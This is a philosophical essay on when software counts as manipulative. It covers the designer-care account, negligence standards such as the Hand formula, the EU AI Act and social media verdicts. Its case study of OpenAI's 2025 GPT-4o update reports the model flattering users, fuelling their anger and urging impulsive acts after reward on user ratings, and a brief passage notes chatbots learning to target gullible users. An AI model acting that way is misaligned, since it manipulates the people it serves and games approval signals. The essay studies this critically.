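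Harm can also be spread across many users. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro discuss a campaign by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica before the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. The firm amplified "Do So!", an existing protest movement, to encourage young people not to vote. It expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans to vote anyway because their parents told them to, which would help the party it was working for. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later boasted that this had swung the result by about 6%, though he was known for exaggerating.

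Pham and colleagues call this "emergent manipulation" because it happens at the level of the group. The campaign didn't single out particular voters, and it may not have seriously undermined anybody's autonomy. It needed to change the behaviour of only a few of the many people it reached.

Their definition, adapted from Klenk's, still requires a manipulator, although the name might suggest otherwise. The manipulator aims to get a group to do something and disregards whether his tactic reveals any reasons for it. Cambridge Analytica plainly had such an aim, so the example doesn't show that manipulation can occur without a manipulator. It does show that a designer could check her system carefully and still miss a problem because she looked only at individual users. A recommender might learn that cynical posts about politics keep young people scrolling, and those posts might reduce voting slightly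 more in one ethnic group than in another. No individual's feed would look alarming. Yet a person who did this deliberately would be doing what Cambridge Analytica did, so it would count as a manipulative way of interacting, and the designer would have to examine the effects on whole groups to find it.

Pham and colleagues also describe "fragmented" manipulation, in which a message reaches people through trusted sources who may not know where it came from. For example, Russia's Internet Research Agency built networks of fake social media groups that seemed to belong to real American movements. The agency clearly meant to manipulate people, but the makers of the platforms did not.

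Even if these makers took too little care to keep such campaigns out, it doesn't follow that their platforms were manipulative. A postal service with lax checks doesn't become manipulative when swindlers use it. But if a platform's algorithm promotes the swindlers' posts because users react to them so strongly, the platform is itself influencing people in those ways, and its makers' precautions are relevant.

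Finally, there may be no designer. A cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, which gets a much smaller bird to feed it as if it were a brood. Biologists often describe this as manipulation. Nobody designed the cuckoo, so the account doesn't apply to it. A defender can reply that the account is only about technology. But if biologists are using the word in roughly its ordinary sense, the cuckoo is manipulative because of what its call does and why the call persists. We would expect the same kind of explanation for an app that does something similar.

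### Is the system manipulative, or is the designer at fault?

A kettle that gives people electric shocks is defective even if its maker tested it thoroughly. If she didn't test it, that may explain how the defect got past her and why she should pay for the damage, but the kettle is defective because it gives people shocks. The designer-care account seems to mix up two similar explanations. We call the revision app manipulative because of how it behaves, and blame its designer for her carelessness.

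A defender could reply that "manipulative" differs from "defective" because it is partly an accusation, and an accusation has to be against someone. If an app harms people in a way that nobody could have prevented, there is no one to accuse, and we should call the harm an accident. This is probably the best argument for the account. It fits the fact that people who call an app manipulative are usually complaining about the company that made it.

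But it makes blame part of what manipulation is, and most philosophers who write about manipulation have good reasons to separate the two. The sulking child is hardly to blame for manipulating her father, and the interrogator looking for a bomb may not be to blame at all. If we can call these people manipulative without blaming them, it is unclear why an app should count as manipulative only when someone is to blame for it.

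The account is more convincing as an explanation of when a *company* has manipulated its users through its software. If the company neither intended nor could have foreseen what its app would do, it seems unfair to say that the company manipulated anyone. If it could easily have found out and never looked, the charge is much more reasonable, though someone who insists that manipulation requires intent would still prefer to call the company negligent. The designer's care would then affect who we say manipulated the users, while the app's behaviour would determine whether the app is manipulative.

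The company that apologised for its app wrote that the app had manipulated its customers and that the company should have checked. A company that had checked properly could write, without contradiction, "our app manipulated you, although we did everything anyone could reasonably have asked." The designer-care account implies that this could never be true, because it holds that the failure to check is what makes the app manipulative. Whether the company had really taken those precautions would probably matter to customers only in deciding how angry to be.

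## How much care is enough

The designer-care account needs a standard of care, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that the designer of a manipulative system did not take "sufficient care". Judges and writers on the ethics of technology have long had to decide what counts as sufficient, and both usually begin with what the designer could have foreseen.

### What a designer can foresee

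Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, proposed eight principles for people who build technology meant to change what users think or do. One of them makes the creators responsible for "all reasonably predictable outcomes" of its use. A flow chart in the article sorts the possible outcomes roughly like this:

| Outcome | If it is ethical, the designer is | If it is unethical, the designer is |
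|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander agree with the designer-care account that a designer can be at fault for something she never intended. Suppose someone persuades a stranger to eat more fruit, and the stranger dies of an allergic reaction to a kumquat. They don't hold the persuader responsible, because few people are allergic to kumquats, but they would if the allergy were common. They add that predicting outcomes takes a lot of testing with users. For example, the makers of a crying doll designed to put teenagers off parenthood should realise that it may cry the night before an exam, or that some teenagers may enjoy looking after it and want a real baby.

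Whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome depends on how specifically we describe it. The makers of the revision app probably couldn't have predicted that it would send reminders at one in the morning to pupils who had just got a bad mark, but they could have predicted that software rewarded for getting children to open an app might find an unpleasant way of doing so.

The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were exploring, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The court decided that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. By the same reasoning, a designer needs to foresee only the kind of influence her system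 might exert. The kind has to be fairly specific, since it is always foreseeable that something will go wrong. For example, theYes-or-no question of whether a system may make people feel guilty for leaving is specific enough to test.

Designers can also foresee more as researchers publish their results. In 2023, a developer could perhaps have been surprised that a chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to single out gullible users. That excuse has been much weaker since 2024, when this happened in experiments.

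But a designer can foresee a danger and still not know what to do about it. Every car maker can foresee that some people will die in its cars, and we don't call a company careless just for selling cars.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide which precautions people owe each other. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the seriousness of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who fails to take those precautions is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

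Precautions seldom remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare their cost with the expected loss they prevent. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss from *P*₀ to *P*₁, it is due when

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that helps people with their budgets. There is a 0.3 chance that the assistant will learn to pressure customers into bad loans, which would cost them $1,000,000 in total. A $50,000 review would lower that chance to 0.1. The review reduces the expected loss by (0.3 − 0.1) × $1,000,000 = $200,000. This is four times the cost of the review, so the company is negligent if it skips it.

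A second review would cost the company another $50,000 and lower the chance from 0.1 to 0.07. This would prevent an expected loss of only $30,000, so due care doesn't require the second review.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| One review | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Two reviews | $100,000 | $70,000 | $170,000 |

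The formula thus determines how much care is enough. It also explains how a careful designer can end up with a harmful product, since a one in ten chance of harm remains even after the review.

The answer depends on whose losses we count. If only a tenth of the customers' losses led to a successful claim, the company would expect the review to save it $20,000 and might decide not to do the review. The formula includes everyone's losses, even those of people who never complain. This matters because manipulation often causes each person only a small loss. If an app wastes 20 cents' worth of time for each of a million users, the total loss is $200,000, though no individual user would bother to write to the company.

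It is less clear what to count as the burden. When the invented social app stopped sending misleading and pressuring notifications, its users opened it 44% less often. Suppose this costs the company $250,000 in advertising revenue and spares users $200,000 worth of harm. On a simple reading of the formula, the company may keep sending the notifications. But the company earns that $250,000 by pressuring people, and it shouldn't count as a burden, just as a burglar can't count the money he would have stolen as a cost of not stealing. The sensible response is to exclude profits that depend on manipulation, but then we have to know which influences are manipulative before we can apply the formula.

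The numbers are also hard to estimate. Hand acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that courts can rarely put figures on these quantities. A developer who has never measured how often her chatbot makes people feel guilty has little basis for setting the probability at 0.3 rather than 0.03.

### Manipulation that costs nobody anything

Even with perfect figures, the formula has a serious limit. Suppose a savings app sends its users stories written by a language model. One is about Ruth, an invented customer who lost her home because she had no savings, and the app presents her as real. The story frightens Paul into putting aside $50 a month. He can easily afford it, and a year later he is glad of the money. The app's designer never checked whether the stories were true.

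Paul has lost nothing, and we can suppose the designer could have predicted this. *L* is therefore zero, and so is the expected loss, however likely the app is to mislead people. Any precaution that takes money or effort would be a greater burden than the expected loss, so the designer owed Paul no care at all.

If this is what "sufficient care" means, the designer took sufficient care by doing nothing, and the app isn't manipulative on the designer-care account. But if a friend had invented Ruth to get Paul to save, we would say the friend manipulated him for his own good. A standard based on harm would therefore make harmless manipulation impossible for software, although it is common between people. It would also confuse the identification question with one possible answer to the evaluation question.

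To fix the formula by counting manipulation itself as a loss, we would have to price it, and we have no basis for choosing $5 a person over $500. Sophie Gibert, who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, would presumably choose zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers". If misleading Paul is wrong because it treats him as a device to be operated, a price seems the wrong way to express that, since it would imply that treating him this way becomes acceptable once preventing it gets expensive enough.

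The law does protect people from some interference regardless of the result. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota surgeon had permission to operate on a patient's right ear. Once she was unconscious, he decided that the left ear needed surgery more and operated on that one. The court held that this was battery, however skilfully he had done it. But battery is an intentional wrong, and a negligence claim requires damage, so neither is a good model for influence that is both careless and harmless, as in the story about Ruth.

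### Aims, tests and monitoring

An alternative is to define sufficient care by its purpose. If manipulation is influencing people without concern for whether they see their reasons, designers take care by building that concern into the system. This fills a gap in the designer-care account with a standard from the lack-of-concern account, though someone could accept that standard without accepting the rest of Klenk's view.

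Klenk's 2024 research agenda uses an approach called design for values, in which engineers turn an abstract value, in this case non-manipulation, into concrete requirements. Designers work out what the value means, ask the people affected what they think it means, and build something, repeating these steps until the requirements are specific enough to follow. Klenk leaves the concrete requirements to later work, but his arguments limit what they could be. An example is his digital health assistant, which tells a user that she should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal.

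Designers must first decide what to reward. If they reward the assistant whenever users order fewer takeaways, shaming users may work as well as explaining things to them, or better. They could instead reward it when users can explain the point afterwards, as with the revision app, though fewer people would then probably cancel their takeaways. Klenk accepts that designers have to balance non-manipulation against other values, as engine designers balance cost against sustainability. He leaves open whether the benefits of a manipulative public health campaign could outweigh the manipulation, and whether it matters that some users might willingly choose an assistant that manipulates them.

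Testing the assistant is hard because one can't tell from the words of a message whether it is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would therefore miss some manipulation and block many harmless messages.

Klenk's idea of comparing the chosen method with one chosen to reveal reasons is more promising. The designers could set up a second copy of the model, instructed only to explain, and give both copies the same thousand users. Most differences would mean little. One copy might write shorter sentences, for example. It would be more worrying if the two copies said much the same to most users, but the original added a remark about shame whenever a user's messages suggested that she already disliked her body. The second copy's replies would show that she could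 be told the same things about the meal without that remark.

Someone also has to judge the differences, and users, though an obvious choice, may be unreliable. Klenk warns that people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation, and that their judgements about it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. A system might even change its users' minds about what manipulation is. Someone who has used the assistant for a year may have come to think of shaming as ordinary encouragement, so it would be wise to include judges who have never used it.

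Finally, designers have to keep watching a system after its release. Klenk mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which worked well at first but went wrong as it adapted to what users told it. He follows the philosopher Ibo van de Poel in recommending prolonged monitoring.

How much monitoring is enough depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose the assistant shames one user in a thousand. If the designers read 200 conversations, each with a different randomly chosen user, they have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing even one example. They would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the company has ten million users, the assistant shames ten thousand of them at this rate. A company that reads 200 conversations and finds nothing has therefore learned very little about whether its assistant is shaming thousands of people.

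Hand's idea is still useful, because the company can't read every conversation and can reasonably ask whether reading another 3,000 would protect enough people to be worth the effort. But it should count everyone the assistant might manipulate, including people who lose nothing as a result.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company explained the withdrawal briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the longer account, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

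The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had not released the update untested. It ran:

- automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness;
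- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model, known internally as "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly about malicious users but also about how the model answers questions on topics such as suicide and health;
- a trial with a small number of users, which measured their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the model.

OpenAI did not track sycophancy in the tests it used to decide whether to release a model, although its staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions, when the automated tests looked good and the trial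 users seemed to like the model. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company had just begun to reward the model for thumbs up and then partly relied on thumbs up to check the result. A model that flatters people would probably do well on that test. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on the measure that had helped cause the problem.

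OpenAI was reckless if the people who approved the launch recognised the risk and went ahead anyway. They knew that experienced testers were uneasy, and the company knew in general that the model might become sycophantic, but by OpenAI's account nobody clearly connected the two. If so, negligence is the better description. A reasonable developer who had discussed sycophancy for some time, and had just started rewarding the model for users' approval, would have tested for it before releasing the update to a service with 500 million weekly users.

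OpenAI has a fair defence for launching the update. Vague warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, and a company that withheld every update that felt slightly off would release very few. But this doesn't excuse the missing test, which OpenAI could have built months earlier. If the update did each weekly user one cent's worth of harm on average, the total would be $5 million. A test that lowered the chance of this by 10 percentage points would prevent an expected loss of $500,000, which is probably more than the test would cost.

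All the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would rather be found to have overlooked a risk than to have knowingly taken one. If internal messages showed that a manager had dismissed a specific warning about flattery, the verdict would change to recklessness. But if the verdict of negligence is right, the repaired designer-care account implies that ChatGPT was manipulative for those few days, provided that such flattery is a manipulative way of interacting with users and a test would have caught it.

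The company responded quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to:

- include tests for sycophancy in its release process;
- let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
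- sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even subtle updates, together with their known limitations.

These promises are mostly about tests and monitoring. OpenAI's change to what it rewards is less convincing. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people can be satisfied with a flatterer for years, so a model could still earn this reward without showing anyone a reason. The company's promise to train the model explicitly away from sycophancy and add safeguards for honesty comes closer to what Klenk's view would require.

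### Intent, care and effect in the law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. As the law firm Wiggin notes, the ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article would therefore not ban the savings app that invented Ruth.

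"Purposefully" and "effect" seem to conflict, since it is odd to do something purposefully that is merely an effect. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the Commission approved in draft that February, offer an interpretation, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines count a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence or control someone's behaviour or "objectively" aims to. Manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

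An objective aim that nobody needs to have in mind sounds much like a function. A regulator could say that a chatbot that keeps pleading with users to stay because the pleas work has the objective aim of keeping them, whatever its makers wanted. The Act doesn't make carelessness part of the offence, but under Article 99, authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set the fine. The designer's state of mind therefore bears on how severely a company is punished, but not on whether its system is manipulative. This is close to the division that seemed most plausible for the designer-care account.

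American courts have instead approached social media through negligence. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, blamed her mental health problems on her addiction to social media. Her suit alleged that the companies had failed to warn of the risks (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Whether a warning would have been enough depends on what was wrong with the platforms. It might help users who don't realise that a feature is designed to keep them scrolling, but it would do little for those who know and still can't stop.

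According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence. They awarded $3 million in damages, 70% of it against Meta, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, which in California law includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, even without an intention to injure anyone. The jury therefore thought the companies had done something worse than overlook a risk.

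In *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), the Associated Press summarized the decision as a finding that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users "without concern for their well being". The wording resembles Klenk's, but his account is about whether the companies chose their methods to show users reasons, not whether they cared about users' well-being.

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and Google argued that YouTube isn't a social media site. The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case also concerned a platform's duties to children, but the danger came from other users, so we can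 learn little from it about manipulation by design.

The rules differ in what someone has to prove:

| Rule | Intent | Lack of care | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not required, since the effect is enough | Not required, but can affect the fine | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Negligence, as in Los Angeles | Not required | Required | Actual harm |
| Punitive damages for malice in California | Intent to injure, or conscious disregard of others' rights or safety | More than negligence | Actual harm |
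| Designer-care account, as repaired | Not required | Required | Manipulative interaction, harmful or not |

Broadly, liability under the AI Act depends on effect, negligence liability depends on care and effect, and punitive damages depend on something close to intent or recklessness. Only the designer-care account covers manipulation that is careless but harmless. OpenAI's update probably would not have broken American negligence law without proof that it did serious harm, or the European ban without proof that it did or was likely to do such harm.

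### Is an honest oversight blameworthy?

A finding of negligence doesn't settle whether anyone deserves moral blame. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an Englishman's haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement. The court still held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, which seems hard on him if his best judgement was poor. We might think he should pay for the cottages without thinking he was a bad man.

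The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people are rarely to blame for wrongs they commit unwittingly. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as not asking an obvious question.
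3. Either she knew at the time that this earlier failure was wrong, or she was ignorant of that too, and we have to go back another step.

On one argument, a designer is to blame for what she does in ignorance only if her ignorance began with something she knew was wrong. Suppose Nadia designs a shopping app and never tests it for manipulation because it hasn't occurred to her that she should. In Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), Klenk writes that he was baffled to learn how highly design students regard *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's guide to building habit-forming products. If Nadia trained among students who admired the book, we could trace her ignorance back to her first lecture without finding a moment when she knowingly did wrong. The argument would then clear her of blame, even if her customers regretted their purchases.

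The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people can be to blame for failing to take a precaution if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take it. Nadia could have tested the app, and could have thought to, since journalists and researchers have been writing about manipulative design for years. We constantly criticize people for not thinking of something, though a defender of the regress will ask what would have made Nadia think of testing. If a friend forgets to pick you up from the airport, you don't usually excuse him just because he wasn't thinking about you.

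Angela Smith explains why we blame people for such lapses differently. She argues that what we notice and remember often reflects what we care about. If Nadia checks that every button works on twelve sizes of screen but never reads what the app tells people who try to leave, this suggests that she cares more about the buttons. On Smith's view, her oversight is blameworthy because it shows a lack of concern for her users. This would bring the designer-care account closer to Klenk's, but it doesn't fit every lapse. George Sher describes a woman who is distracted by a problem at her children's school and forgets that she has left the family dog in a hot car. She can be to blame even if she loves the dog.

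Hart's view probably works best for designers because it distinguishes between people who had different opportunities. A company with researchers studying emotional reliance had a fair chance to discover what was wrong with its app, while a student building her first app alone may not have. Opportunities also vary among employees. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold programmers more accountable than an artist who paints a billboard, because programmers create something that does the persuading itself. They also reject the excuse that someone was only doing work for hire. But a junior programmer who asks for a test and is refused has done much of what we could expect of her.

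Even if only knowing wrongs deserve blame, few designers could escape it by avoiding a close look at their products, because deciding not to look is usually a knowing choice. A manager who cancels a test because the result might be awkward is to blame on any of these views, even if she never learns what the test would have shown.

A company can also make the philosophical dispute matter less by requiring someone to ask whether a product might manipulate people. Suppose that before each release, a named person must record on a form which manipulative behaviours the team tested for and what it found. If she leaves the form blank, she knows she has skipped a precaution, and if she releases the product despite the risk, she is reckless rather than negligent. OpenAI's promise to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch has a similar effect. If OpenAI released another flattering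 model without testing for flattery, it could no longer say that nobody had made the connection.
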